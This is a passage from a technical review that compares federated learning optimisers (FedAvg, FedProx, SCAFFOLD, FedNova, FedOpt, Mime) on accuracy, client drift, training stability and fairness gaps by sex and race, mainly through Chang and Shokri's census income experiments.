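Karimireddy and colleagues first trained a network with two hidden layers to recognise EMNIST characters, with ten local passes per round. Mime and MimeLite performed nearly identically and were about seven times as fast as FedAvg with server momentum. SCAFFOLD and FedProx were slower than FedAvg. Momentum helped FedAvg slightly and Mime a lot. Training became slower and less stable when parties updated the momentum during their local steps instead of keeping it fixed.

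A larger comparison held total traffic equal across methods, so Mime and MimeLite, which send more per party, used fewer parties. In the EMNIST and Shakespeare tasks, FedAvg used 20 parties per round and Mime with Adam used five. In the Mime variants, half of the round's parties computed only the gradient at the global model, and the other half trained. The runs lasted 1,000 rounds, and each training party made one pass over its data per round. Each cell below gives validation accuracy in per cent for FedAvg, MimeLite and Mime, in that order. FedAvg applies the named optimiser at the server, as in FedOpt.

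| Optimiser | EMNIST, logistic regression | EMNIST, image network | Shakespeare | Stack Overflow, next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 66.8 / 66.8 / 67.4 | 85.8 / 85.8 / 85.3 | 56.7 / 56.7 / 56.1 | 23.8 / 23.8 / 12.5 |
| Momentum | 67.4 / 67.4 / 67.5 | 85.7 / 86.0 / 85.9 | 55.4 / 49.8 / 53.6 | 22.2 / 19.9 / 19.3 |
| Adam | 67.3 / 68.0 / 68.0 | 85.9 / 86.4 / 86.6 | 18.5 / 54.0 / 54.1 | 3.2 / 21.5 / 22.8 |
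| Adagrad | 67.6 / 66.6 / 67.4 | 86.3 / 85.5 / 86.3 | 55.5 / 56.8 / 57.1 | 24.2 / 23.8 / 14.7 |

The sevenfold speed-up did not bring a similar gain in final accuracy. When each method uses its best optimiser for each task, Mime beats FedAvg by 0.3 to 0.4 points on the first three tasks and trails it by 1.4 points on Stack Overflow. Differences of a few tenths of a point could easily be due to chance.

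Mime does poorly on Stack Overflow, where FedAdagrad does well. A party's own gradient is zero for words missing from its data, but the average gradient c is not, so Mime's correction makes the party adjust the parameters for those words at every local step. With plain steps, accuracy fell from 23.8% to 12.5%.

FedAdam reached only 3.2% on the same task, compared with the 25.2% that Reddi and colleagues had obtained. Karimireddy and colleagues attribute the difference to tuning. They kept the server step size η_s at 1 and the optimiser's other settings at their usual central-training values, whereas Reddi and colleagues had searched for good values of both η_s and τ. Mime and MimeLite worked best with the usual values. This is a practical advantage because tuning requires repeated runs, and at about three minutes per round on real phones, a run of 1,000 rounds takes two days. The time depends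 little on how much data the phones send, which is why Karimireddy and colleagues care more about the number of rounds than about traffic.

### The five methods compared

In the table, both parties join every round and take ten local steps of size 0.1, using plain gradient steps wherever the method allows a choice. The exception is FedProx, whose figure is for each party minimising its penalised loss exactly, with μ = 1. Ten steps of size 0.1 would give 6.42 instead. The pooled optimum is 8.00, and FedAvg settles at 6.04.

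| Method | What it changes | Extra storage between rounds | Extra traffic compared with FedAvg | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedProx | Adds a penalty for moving away from the global model | None | None | 6.15 |
| SCAFFOLD | Corrects each local gradient with stored gradients | One control variate at each party and one at the server | One control variate in each direction | 8.00 |
| FedNova | Divides each party's change by its number of local steps | None | One number from each party | 6.04 |
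| FedOpt | Applies momentum or adaptive steps to the average change | Optimiser statistics at the server | None | 6.04 |
| Mime | Corrects each local gradient with fresh gradients and applies fixed server statistics | Optimiser statistics at the server | Gradient from each party; average gradient and statistics to each party | 8.00 |
| MimeLite | Applies fixed server statistics in local steps | Optimiser statistics at the server | Gradient from each party; statistics to each party | 6.04 (7.98 with momentum of 0.9) |

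## How large the accuracy gains proved to be

The designers of all five methods reported gains over FedAvg on at least some tasks. Li, Diao and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos*, ran an early independent comparison of FedAvg, FedProx, SCAFFOLD and FedNova. They used six image datasets and three tabular ones, and divided the records among the parties in six ways:

| Skew | How the records are divided |
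|---|---|
| Labels | Each party holds a fixed number of classes, sometimes only one |
| Labels | The parties share out each class in random proportions |
| Features | Parties hold equal random parts, but each party's images are noisier than the last one's |
| Features | Each of four parties holds points from two opposite corners of an artificial cube |
| Features | Each party holds digits written by different people |
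| Quantities | The parties' data follow the same distribution but differ in size |

The random proportions come from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter controls how even they are. When the parameter is 10, the parties' shares are similar, while at 0.1 a few parties hold most of each class.

In the main tests, ten parties took part in all 50 rounds and made ten passes over their data in each. No method was most accurate in every test. FedProx usually did best when labels or data quantities were skewed, and SCAFFOLD when features were skewed, but their lead over FedAvg was often below one percentage point. The table gives percentage test accuracy on CIFAR-10 images.

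| Division of the images | FedAvg | FedProx | SCAFFOLD | FedNova |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 70.4 | 70.2 | 71.5 | 69.5 |
| Feature skew (noise) | 68.9 | 69.3 | 70.1 | 68.5 |
| Label skew (random proportions) | 68.2 | 67.9 | 69.8 | 66.8 |
| Label and feature skew | 66.1 | 64.8 | 67.8 | 65.9 |

When the data are divided evenly, all parties take the same number of local steps and FedNova is the same algorithm as FedAvg. Their scores still differ by 0.9 points, so differences of that size are probably due to chance. SCAFFOLD's lead over FedAvg is slightly larger, at 1.1 to 1.7 points, and appears in every row. But most of that lead is present even when the parties' data hardly differ, so correcting for heterogeneity cannot be its main cause.

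FedProx shows a similar pattern on Adult, a set of US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. When Li and colleagues split the records evenly among clients, FedProx reached 84.8% accuracy and FedAvg 82.6%. FedProx's penalty may have limited overfitting. FedProx also had a tuning advantage, because Li and colleagues tried four penalties and reported the best result.

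### When the corrections failed

The largest differences in the 2021 benchmark arose where FedNova and SCAFFOLD did much worse than FedAvg. On covtype, a tabular dataset with two classes, FedAvg scored about 88% whether or not the parties held equal amounts of data. When only the amounts were made unequal, FedNova fell from 87.9% to 51.2%, and SCAFFOLD fell from 88.0% to 63.2%, with a standard deviation of 21 points over three runs.

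Objective inconsistency does little harm when the parties' data follow the same distribution, so it cannot explain FedNova's collapse. Overshooting might. Suppose all parties share one optimum and reach it in every round. FedAvg then lands on it immediately, but FedNova multiplies the move by

(Σ_k p_k K_k) · (Σ_k p_k / K_k),

where p_k is party k's share of the data and K_k its number of local steps. If steps are proportional to data, this equals N Σ_k p_k² for N parties. The multiplier is 1 when the parties are equally large. For ten parties with sizes drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.5, a setting in which Li and colleagues saw FedNova's accuracy jump about, it averages 2.5. At that value, the model lands on the far side of the optimum, one and a half times as far away as before, and moves further out each round.

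With only one class per party, FedProx clearly beat the other methods, although its training was unstable. In this setting, SCAFFOLD and FedNova failed to improve over the rounds on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues also ran CIFAR-10 with 100 parties, ten of which took part in each round, and SCAFFOLD did badly under every division of the data. They attributed this to the parties updating their control variates too rarely.

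In *Not All Federated Learning Algorithms Are Created Equal*, Baumgart, Shin and colleagues (2024) compared the resource use and stability of FedAvg, FedProx, SCAFFOLD, FedAdam, FedYogi and FedDyn. FedDyn, a 2021 method, combines a FedProx-style penalty with a correction like SCAFFOLD's but sends no extra data. The researchers counted a run as a catastrophic failure if accuracy fell by more than half in one round.

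With a local step size of 0.1 and no gradient clipping (a cap on gradient size), SCAFFOLD failed in one of ten runs on evenly divided CIFAR-10 images and in all ten once the Dirichlet parameter was 1 or lower. FedDyn failed in 40% to 100% of runs at those levels. FedAvg, FedProx and FedYogi never failed, and FedAdam failed in two runs of one setting. SCAFFOLD and FedDyn stopped failing when the step size was reduced to about 0.03, so their failures depended on tuning.

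FedDyn was the most accurate method after a given number of rounds, but its 100 rounds took 58% longer than FedAvg's. FedAdam and FedYogi were about as accurate as FedDyn after the same number of hours, until their 100 rounds ended. SCAFFOLD took 34% longer than FedAvg, and FedProx took 37% longer. Some of this extra time depends on how the method is programmed. Baumgart and colleagues wrote SCAFFOLD's correction into the loss function, so the software had to differentiate it at every step. Li and colleagues subtracted the correction directly from the gradient and measured 197 seconds per round, against 193 for FedAvg.

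Baumgart and colleagues also measured how evenly the final model performed across parties, using the standard deviation of its accuracy on each party's own test data. On heterogeneous data, the standard deviation was 2.5% to 4.3% higher with SCAFFOLD than with FedAvg, and lower with FedAdam, FedYogi and FedDyn than with FedAvg. These percentages are relative, so a standard deviation of 10 percentage points with FedAvg would be at most 10.4 with SCAFFOLD.

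### Results from 2025 and 2026

The largest network in the 2024 tests had 22 million parameters, while the models Lei and colleagues tested in 2025 had up to 32 billion. The amount of accuracy a better optimiser could recover depends on how uneven the data are. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three values of the Dirichlet parameter.

| Task | 10 (nearly even) | 0.1 | 0.001 (most uneven) |
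|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting newsgroup posts | 74.8 | 74.7 | 44.2 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 57.0 | 54.2 | 47.9 |
| ImageNet images | 80.7 | 80.3 | 77.7 |
| Language understanding | 82.9 | 78.1 | 60.5 |

Between 10 and 0.1, accuracy fell by 0.1 to 4.8 points. Most of the loss came below 0.1, a range Milasheuski and colleagues class as extreme. If the parties' data are only moderately uneven, even a method that removed the whole effect of heterogeneity would therefore gain at most a few points on these tasks.

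Lei and colleagues base their explanation, the distance between the parties' optima, on a theorem. Let w_i* be party i's optimum, w̄ the average of these optima, and λ_i the smallest curvature of the party's loss nearby. If the losses are convex in that region, the overall loss F satisfies

F(w) ≥ average over i of [ F_i(w_i*) + (λ_i / 2) · (‖w_i* − w̄‖ − ‖w − w̄‖)² ].

They conclude that no shared model can fit all the data perfectly. That is true in the two-party example, but the inequality does not prove it. Its bound is 5 at w = 8, where the loss is 20, and zero at w = 10.

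In September 2026, *FedIncome* (Amed, Sen and Banerjee) compared five methods for predicting borrowers' incomes from credit records, with 50 US states standing in for separate lenders. Training used loans from 2015 to 2017 and lasted ten rounds, with 15 states in each round. The table gives results on loans from 2018. R² is the share of the variation in income that the model explains.

| Method | R² | Average error (% of income) |
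|---|---|---|
| Centralised model | 0.619 | 35.6 |
| FedNova | 0.608 | 31.8 |
| FedAvg | 0.604 | 31.8 |
| FedProx | 0.591 | 32.0 |
| FedAdam | 0.578 | 38.0 |
| SCAFFOLD | 0.471 | 54.7 |

FedNova's lead over FedAvg is only 0.004 and comes from a single random seed. SCAFFOLD's last place probably reflects its settings more than the method. Amed and colleagues gave it a server step size of 0.1, so each round moved the global model by only a tenth of the average change. Even if the average change in every round had been exactly what was needed to reach the final model, ten rounds would have covered only 65% of the initial distance. Each state also took part about three times, so roughly a third of all local training took place before the state had stored a control variate. Amed and colleagues warn against treating the ranking as general.

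Models with similar overall accuracy can differ more in their errors for particular groups of people. FedNova and the centralised model differed by 0.011 in R², but FedNova underestimated the incomes of the highest-earning third by $26,424 on average, compared with $16,140 for the centralised model. FedNova overestimated the incomes of the lowest-earning third by $11,206, compared with $13,917 for the centralised model. The two models used different data preparation, so federated training may not be the only cause.

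SCAFFOLD's 1.7-point accuracy gain on CIFAR-10 also does not show how an equal gain would affect different groups if the model made predictions about people. Such a gain would mean 17 more correct predictions per 1,000 people. If all 17 were for members of a 100-person minority, that group's accuracy would rise by 17 points, but if accuracy rose equally in every group, the gaps between groups would stay the same.

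### How much drift matters on realistic data

FedAvg often works well, even though in theory drift can badly slow it down or leave it at the wrong model. Wang, Das and colleagues (2022), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data*, argue that the theory relies on the wrong measure. Most proofs assume a limit on how much the parties' gradients differ. But the global model moves by the average of the parties' movements, and individual movements can be large and still cancel.

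Their alternative measure is the average drift at the optimum, ρ. Every party starts at the pooled optimum and takes K local steps of size η, and ρ is the size of the average change in their models divided by ηK. In the two-party example, ten steps of size 0.1 move the average model from the optimum of 8 to 6.39. Since ηK is 1, ρ is 1.61.

Suppose two more parties mirror the first two around 8, one with curvature 1 and optimum 16, the other with curvature 4 and optimum 6. Every party's gradient at 8 still has size 8, so the usual measure of heterogeneity is unchanged. But the four movements cancel, so ρ is zero and FedAvg settles at 8 regardless of how many local steps the parties take. SCAFFOLD and Mime would have no error to remove at the fixed point, but the parties' losses there would still be as unequal as before.

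Wang and colleagues show that such cancellation can arise naturally in linear regression. If inputs and outcomes are related in the same way at every party and only the inputs differ, the parties' gradients at the true model come only from random noise in their records, which averages out. With M parties of n records each, the gradients differ by order 1/√n, but ρ is only of order 1/√(nM). For losses that curve upwards in every direction, they prove that FedAvg with exact gradients approaches the optimum exponentially fast, to within a squared error of order ρ².

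Wang and colleagues also measured ρ on two datasets that divide naturally into parties, EMNIST characters by writer and Stack Overflow posts by user. They trained a model without local steps to approximate the pooled optimum, then let the parties train from there. ρ stayed close to zero as the number of local steps grew. In a FedAvg run on EMNIST, the bound from earlier proofs was about ten times the actual bias at rounds 50 and 100. They accept that drift does harm on artificially divided data. Where ρ is large, they suggest giving each party its own model instead of designing a better optimiser for a shared model.

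Patel and colleagues replied in 2024 that a small ρ does not explain why local steps help. In their example, the model has two parameters, and one party's loss depends only on the first while the other's depends only on the second. The pooled optimum minimises both losses, so ρ is zero. But each party corrects only its own parameter, and averaging with the other party's unchanged value undoes half the correction. However long the parties train in each round, the distance to the optimum at best halves.

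Doubling the server step size would solve this example in one round, but Patel and colleagues prove that no choice of step sizes works in general. For every number of rounds R, there is a convex problem with a shared optimum on which FedAvg's error is still of order 1/R, even with unlimited local steps. Gradient descent without local steps can guarantee the same rate, and an accelerated version can guarantee 1/R².

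The two results are compatible. Wang and colleagues assume that each party's loss function curves upwards in all directions, while in Patel and colleagues' example each is flat in one direction. The reply is therefore about speed, not the measurements of ρ. Patel and colleagues conclude that the theory must also limit how much the parties' curvatures differ, and conjecture that local steps help when that difference is small. In August 2026, Khandelwal and colleagues still described FedAvg's good performance on heterogeneous data as lacking a theoretical guarantee.

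If ρ is as small on hospital or lending data as on these two datasets, removing drift would barely move FedAvg's fixed point, and any effect on gaps between groups would have to come from something else. Neither paper measured these gaps.

### Why rankings conflict

Even on the same task, studies can rank the optimisers in opposite orders. In *Local Epochs as Optimal Stopping*, SCAFFOLD did best on the Shakespeare next-character task, beating the paper's own method by 4.8 points. In *FedOAED* (2025), SCAFFOLD stalled near 20% on Shakespeare, while FedProx levelled off near 45%. Both papers attribute the difficulties they report with SCAFFOLD to partial participation, but that cannot explain why it did well on Shakespeare in one study and badly in the other. Tuning may explain part of the difference, since a step size three times too large was enough to make SCAFFOLD fail in Baumgart and colleagues'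 tests.

The local optimiser can also affect a comparison. In *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm*, a hospital study from October 2026, SCAFFOLD came first by small margins, and about 40% of those margins was due to its local optimiser rather than the control variates. *Subspace Optimization for Efficient Federated Learning under Heterogeneous Data* (2026) ranks SCAFFOLD well above FedAvg on CIFAR-100 with a 110-layer network, but SCAFFOLD followed a different local training schedule, so the computation was not equal.

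The number of rounds matters because the methods progress at different speeds. SCAFFOLD's advantage over FedAvg, for example, can only build up after the first round. Amed and colleagues stopped after 10 rounds, Li and colleagues after 50, and Reddi and colleagues after at least 1,500. Li and colleagues also found that the best amount of local training for FedAvg on CIFAR-10 varied with the number of classes each party had. It was 20 passes per round with one or two classes, and 10 with three.

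The kind of heterogeneity can change how the methods rank even when the other settings stay the same. *Med-MMFL* (2026), a benchmark of six methods on medical data, ranks FedProx first in 7 of 16 settings, mostly heterogeneous ones. FedAvg and SCAFFOLD did best mainly when the parties had similar data, the opposite of what SCAFFOLD's design would suggest. FedNova rarely came first or second, except on one dataset of brain tumour scans, where it came first in 4 of 7 settings and second in 2 more.

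## The 2023 test of all five optimisers on gaps by sex and race

Most comparisons of these methods rank them by accuracy, but Chang and Shokri also measured the gaps between demographic groups. They used FedAvg and each of the five later methods to predict incomes across the United States. With FedAvg, nearly every state got a more accurate model than it could train alone, but in most states the gap between men and women widened. FedProx, FedNova, FedOpt and Mime gave almost the same results as FedAvg. SCAFFOLD produced smaller gaps, but its model was less accurate than the ones the states trained alone.

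### Fifty-one parties with equal amounts of data

The records come from folktables, a collection of prediction tasks built from US census data. Each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico is a party with 1,000 training records and 2,000 test records. The three tasks are to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, has public health insurance, or has a job. The data divide people into two groups by sex and nine by race, and the model receives both attributes as inputs.

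The model was a neural network with one hidden layer of 32 units for the income task and 64 for the other two. In each round, every state made one pass over its records in batches of 32, which took 32 local steps, with a step size of 0.1. Training lasted 200 rounds. Chang and Shokri measured the model's accuracy and gaps on each state's test records, averaged them over the states, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

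The standalone models make 200 passes over one state's 1,000 records, and the centralised model makes 200 passes over all 51,000. A fourth task uses CelebA, a set of 200,000 photographs of celebrities, to predict whether a person is young. The researchers divided the images randomly among the parties and trained a small image network for 500 rounds.

### Wider gaps on income, narrower gaps on health and employment

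Each cell below gives the results for the standalone models, the centralised model and FedAvg, in that order.

| Task and groups | Accuracy (%) | EO gap | DP gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 73.8 / 78.7 / 78.5 | 0.146 / 0.177 / 0.198 | 0.167 / 0.203 / 0.217 |
| Income, by race | 73.8 / 78.7 / 78.5 | 0.506 / 0.478 / 0.514 | 0.321 / 0.307 / 0.322 |
| Health insurance, by sex | 68.3 / 71.4 / 70.9 | 0.042 / 0.034 / 0.029 | 0.019 / 0.015 / 0.013 |
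| Health insurance, by race | 68.3 / 71.4 / 70.9 | 0.226 / 0.170 / 0.161 | 0.108 / 0.079 / 0.072 |
| Employment, by sex | 75.9 / 82.4 / 82.3 | 0.092 / 0.059 / 0.059 | 0.054 / 0.040 / 0.038 |
| Employment, by race | 75.9 / 82.4 / 82.3 | 0.374 / 0.243 / 0.237 | 0.287 / 0.240 / 0.241 |
| Age in photographs, by sex | 81.2 / 85.2 / 86.3 | 0.219 / 0.222 / 0.264 | 0.226 / 0.223 / 0.238 |

On the income task, joining the federation raised a state's accuracy by 4.7 percentage points on average, but it widened the EO gap by sex from 0.146 to 0.198, an increase of about a third. The centralised model had a gap of 0.177, so 0.031 of the 0.052 increase would have happened even if the states had pooled their records, and FedAvg added the other 0.021.

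The DP gap by sex also widened. If more men than women earn over $50,000, an accurate model must have a DP gap, so better predictions could explain part of the increase. They cannot explain the wider EO gap in the same way, because a perfect model would have an EO gap of zero.

On health insurance and employment, FedAvg narrowed every gap. The EO gap by race on employment fell the most, from 0.374 to 0.237. FedAvg's EO gaps on both tasks were also no larger than the centralised model's, so the states got the full benefit of pooling without sharing any records.

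Chang and Shokri note that each group's share varies more between states in the income data than between parties in the other two tasks, which fits the idea that heterogeneity causes the extra gap. The photograph results fit it less well. The parties received random samples of the same images, so their data hardly differed, yet FedAvg's EO gap was 0.042 wider than the centralised model's. Some drift is still possible, because random samples give each party a slightly different optimum. But FedAvg was also more accurate than the centralised model, which suggests that the two training procedures differed in other ways.

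A smaller experiment used photographs of skin lesions from four medical centres, each with 1,500 training images and 400 validation images. The model chose among nine diagnoses, and the fairness gap was the difference in accuracy between men and women. The cells again give standalone, centralised and FedAvg results, averaged over four runs.

| Centre | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy gap by sex |
|---|---|---|
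| 1 | 65.8 / 67.2 / 54.6 | 0.024 / 0.033 / 0.056 |
| 2 | 97.2 / 97.3 / 90.8 | 0.013 / 0.011 / 0.047 |
| 3 | 77.0 / 78.2 / 70.2 | 0.060 / 0.060 / 0.130 |
| 4 | 71.7 / 72.5 / 53.6 | 0.019 / 0.056 / 0.066 |

Here FedAvg was less accurate than the standalone model at every centre, and its gap was wider. Chang and Shokri suggest that client drift caused the low accuracy. Most of the gaps are too small to interpret, though. If a centre's validation images come from 200 men and 200 women and the model is right 70% of the time for both, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.04. Only FedAvg's gap at the third centre is far above that. These data would have been a harder test for the five later methods, because FedAvg left a lot of accuracy to recover, but the study compared those methods only on the income task.

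### Nine racial groups in 2,000 test records

The EO gap by race on income is about 0.5 for almost every model in the study, which seems very large. Much of it may come from small samples. Four of the nine racial categories cover people who are American Indian, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and in many states 2,000 test records will include only a few of them. Calculating the EO gap also means splitting each group by true income. If a state's test data contain only one high-earning Alaska Native, the model's true positive rate for that group can only be 0 or 1.

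Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that the difference between the highest and lowest group rates tends to overstate the true gap. Each group's estimated rate is correct on average, but taking the maximum and minimum favours groups whose estimates happen to be too high or too low.

Suppose a model predicts a high income for 30% of people in every racial group. A state's test data contain one large group, whose measured rate is almost exactly 30%, and four groups of five people each. On average, the measured gap is 0.42, although the true gap is zero. Averaging over 51 states does not remove this error, because the error inflates the measured gap in every state.

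For another measure of differences between groups, the variance of their rates, Lum and colleagues give the exact size of the error:

expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error of the groups' rates.

A proposed estimator subtracts the error. On a standard dataset of US incomes, the usual measures showed statistically significant differences between groups, but the corrected estimator did not.

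The error should be similar for two models with similar predictions, so it matters less when comparing optimisers than when judging how unfair a single model is. The gaps by sex are more reliable, because each state's test data contain many men and women.

### Bias propagation: which states gain and which lose

The gap by sex increased on average, but Chang and Shokri found that the change varied widely between states, while accuracy rose by a similar amount in almost all of them. Joining the federation tended to reduce the gap for states whose standalone models had large gaps and increase it for states with small ones. They call the harm to states with small gaps "bias propagation", in which a few parties with large gaps pass them on to the others through the shared model.

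The same pattern appeared when the researchers divided the photographs unevenly among the parties. In one version, half of the parties held most of the images of women who were not young, the smallest group. In another, a single party held half of those images. In both versions, the parties with the largest standalone gaps benefited, while those with the smallest did worse.

This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because the standalone gap is also part of the fairness benefit it is compared with. If every state had the same federated gap, the correlation would be perfect. Chang and Shokri give standard deviations of 0.071 for the standalone EO gap by sex and 0.050 for FedAvg's, which appear to describe the spread across states. With these values, the correlation would be about 0.8 even if the standalone and FedAvg gaps were unrelated.

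Chang and Shokri therefore also measured each state's influence on the others during training. Let θ_t be the global model after round t, and let θ_{t,−i} be the average of that round's local models without state i. If Δ(θ, D_j) is the fairness gap of model θ on state j's data, the influence of state i on state j is

I_{i,j} = Σ_t [Δ(θ_{t,−i}, D_j) − Δ(θ_t, D_j)].

Suppose state j's gap after one round is 0.20, and would have been 0.19 without state i's update. State i's influence on state j in that round is −0.01, and its total influence is the sum over all rounds. A negative total means state i widened state j's gap.

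On average, states with large standalone gaps had a negative influence, and states with small gaps had a positive one. The standalone gap is not part of the formula for influence, so this correlation does not have the flaw of the first one. The effect accumulated throughout training rather than in a few unusual rounds.

Influence also has limits. With 51 equally weighted states, leaving one out moves the average by only a fiftieth of the distance between the global model and that state's local model. Because the formula holds the rest of training fixed, it measures how each update changed the gap, but not what the final model's gap would have been if the state had never joined.

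The researchers also compared the gap before and after each averaging step. Local training narrowed the model's gap in the state with the smallest standalone gap and widened it in the state with the largest. Averaging then moved the gap in the opposite direction in each state. This resembles client drift, but averaging would mix the states' patterns even without drift. The pooled loss includes every state's records, so its optimum is also a compromise between states with large and small gaps.

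### The weights attached to a person's sex

To find out why the income model treats men and women differently, Chang and Shokri measured how much each input contributes to its predictions. They used Integrated Gradients, a method that moves in a straight line from a reference person's input values to a real person's and adds up how strongly the prediction responds to each input along the way. Their reference person was of the opposite sex and had average values for most other inputs.

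Sex contributed a lot to the prediction, on average raising it for men and lowering it for women. The other inputs contributed similarly for both sexes. Chang and Shokri conclude that the gap arises mainly because the model uses sex directly, rather than because men and women differ in, say, working hours.

The model's dependence on sex declined over time in centralised training. In federated training, it barely changed after 100 rounds and stayed well above the centralised level.

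The dependence on sex must be stored in the parameters that the states exchange. Chang and Shokri looked at the weights that connect the sex input to the first layer. Local training increased these weights relative to the rest of the layer in the state with the largest gap, and reduced them in the state with the smallest. Chang and Shokri then multiplied the 104 parameters associated with sex, out of 1,792 in the finished FedAvg model, by a constant.

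| Multiplier | Accuracy (%) | EO gap by sex | DP gap by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77.9 | 0.05 | 0.067 |
| 1 (original model) | 78.5 | 0.198 | 0.217 |
| 10 | 67 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

Shrinking these weights removed three quarters of the EO gap and cost 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. Rescaling other parameters in the first layer had little effect on the gap. (The number 104 is hard to explain. Each input to a layer of 32 units has 32 weights, so the total should be a multiple of 32.)

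The experiment shows that a small part of the network controls the gap, but not that federated training caused it, because standalone models also depend heavily on sex. The result may also not apply to models that cannot use sex directly, since the work focuses, as Chang and Shokri acknowledge, on models that receive the sensitive attribute as an input. Lenders and employers often leave such attributes out. A model can still pick up their effect from related inputs, such as a postcode that indicates a person's likely race, but there may then be no small set of weights to rescale.

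### The five methods on the income task

In an appendix, Chang and Shokri repeat the income experiment with all five later methods. The table gives averages over five runs, with the standard deviation of each gap in brackets. The centralised results come from the main experiment.

| Training method | Accuracy (%) | EO gap, sex | DP gap, sex | EO gap, race | DP gap, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
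| Standalone | 73.8 | 0.146 (0.007) | 0.167 (0.005) | 0.506 (0.026) | 0.321 (0.011) |
| Centralised | 78.7 | 0.177 (0.030) | 0.203 (0.008) | 0.478 (0.013) | 0.307 (0.012) |
| FedAvg | 78.5 | 0.198 (0.007) | 0.217 (0.005) | 0.514 (0.021) | 0.322 (0.004) |
| FedProx | 78.3 | 0.199 (0.011) | 0.219 (0.009) | 0.515 (0.024) | 0.324 (0.006) |
| SCAFFOLD | 69.5 | 0.099 (0.047) | 0.077 (0.025) | 0.406 (0.213) | 0.233 (0.156) |
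| FedNova | 78.5 | 0.203 (0.008) | 0.220 (0.006) | 0.517 (0.023) | 0.322 (0.004) |
| FedOpt | 78.0 | 0.201 (0.005) | 0.218 (0.004) | 0.525 (0.023) | 0.322 (0.008) |
| Mime | 78.6 | 0.200 (0.010) | 0.218 (0.007) | 0.521 (0.027) | 0.321 (0.010) |

FedProx, FedNova, FedOpt and Mime have EO gaps by sex between 0.199 and 0.203, all slightly above FedAvg's 0.198. Chang and Shokri take this as strong evidence that greater accuracy can come with less fairness, and that the problem is not unique to FedAvg.

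### SCAFFOLD's small gap comes with poor predictions

SCAFFOLD halved FedAvg's EO gap by sex and cut the DP gap by almost two thirds. But its accuracy was 69.5%, below the 73.8% that the states achieved on their own, so joining this federation would have made the average state's predictions less accurate.

A poor model can have a small gap. A model that predicts a low income for everyone makes no favourable predictions for any group, so both gaps are zero. If 65% of people earn $50,000 or less, this model is also right 65% of the time.

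Models between this extreme and FedAvg have gaps in between. For example, a model could use FedAvg's prediction for a random third of people and predict a low income for everyone else. Each group's rate of favourable predictions would be a third of its rate under FedAvg, and the gaps by sex would also shrink to a third, giving an EO gap of 0.066 and a DP gap of 0.072. If 65% of people have low incomes, this model's accuracy would be 69.5%, the same as SCAFFOLD's, but SCAFFOLD's gaps are larger, at 0.099 and 0.077.

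The comparison depends on the assumed share of low incomes. If that share is 60%, a mixture as accurate as SCAFFOLD would have gaps of 0.10 and 0.11. In both cases, poor prediction alone could explain most of SCAFFOLD's apparent advantage. A model that makes few favourable predictions also has less sampling error in its group rates, which reduces the spurious part of the gap by race.

SCAFFOLD's results also varied widely from run to run. The standard deviation of its EO gap by race was 0.213, ten times FedAvg's, so the gap in a single run could be far from the average of 0.406.

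SCAFFOLD probably failed because it was poorly tuned. Chang and Shokri gave every method the same number of local passes as FedAvg and the same local step size, 0.1. SCAFFOLD often collapsed at that step size in Baumgart and colleagues' image tests. Rare participation cannot explain the failure, because all 51 states joined every round and kept their control variates up to date. When researchers tuned SCAFFOLD on hospital records in 2026, it trained well. The 2023 test is therefore weak evidence of how a working version of SCAFFOLD affects the gaps.

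### Why the other four methods match FedAvg

Every state took 32 local steps per round, which makes FedNova the same algorithm as FedAvg. Their EO gaps by sex still differ by 0.005, which gives an idea of how much the results vary for reasons unrelated to the method. The gaps for FedProx, FedOpt and Mime all differ from FedAvg's by less than that.

Chang and Shokri give the value of FedProx's penalty only in their published code, not in the paper. If the penalty was small, FedProx was also nearly the same as FedAvg.

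It is unclear which method the FedOpt row describes. The main text cites the adaptive server optimisers of Reddi and colleagues, but the appendix that discusses the results cites a different method of the same name, from Asad, Moustafa and Ito (2020). Their *FedOpt* does not propose adaptive server steps. It compresses the parties' gradients to reduce traffic, then encrypts them and adds noise for privacy.

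The second citation is probably a mistake. The part of the same appendix on settings cites Reddi and colleagues again. The study also used FedML, a software library whose developers planned to add Reddi and colleagues' optimisers along with FedNova and FedProx (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2020, *FedML*). The README for the study's code, *bias in fl*, doesn't show which method was used, because it lists commands only for FedAvg, centralised and standalone training. If the experiment did use Reddi and colleagues' framework, the paper still doesn't name the server optimiser, which matters because momentum and Adam can behave very differently.

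Mime is the most informative comparison because, with full participation and plain steps, it removes drift in theory, and it trained successfully here. Its EO gap by sex was 0.002 wider than FedAvg's. Given the variation between runs, the true difference probably lies between a decrease of 0.01 and an increase of 0.015. If drift had caused the whole 0.021 difference between FedAvg and the centralised model, and Mime had removed it, the gap should have fallen by more than 0.01. By the same reasoning, Mime's DP gap should have been 0.014 below FedAvg's, but it was 0.001 above. These results suggest that drift did not cause the whole difference in either gap, but this inference rests on five runs and assumes that the untuned version of Mime corrected the drift.

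There may also have been little drift to correct. Each state made only one pass over its data per round. That alone doesn't show that drift was small, since 32 steps of size 0.1 would move FedAvg's fixed point in the two-party example from 8 to 5.09. Better evidence is that FedAvg's accuracy came within 0.2 percentage points of the centralised model's, so drift cannot have reduced its average accuracy much. Chang and Shokri did not measure drift directly, for example through ρ, the average drift at the optimum.

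Similar averages could still hide differences between states. Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026), in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, study Rashomon sets, which are groups of models that are about equally accurate but make different predictions. They define such a set in three ways, requiring the models' performance to match on average over all parties, at a chosen share of the parties, or at one particular party. FedAvg, FedProx, FedNova, FedOpt and Mime are within 0.6 points of each other on average, so they would belong to the same set under the first definition with a tolerance of one point, but might not under the other two. If Mime had narrowed the gap in 25 states and widened it equally in 25 others, the average would not have changed.

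### How much could drift correction change a gap?

If a perfect drift corrector reached the centralised model, it would change a gap by the centralised gap minus FedAvg's gap. Negative numbers in the table mean the gap would narrow.

| Task and groups | Change in EO gap | Change in DP gap |
|---|---|---|
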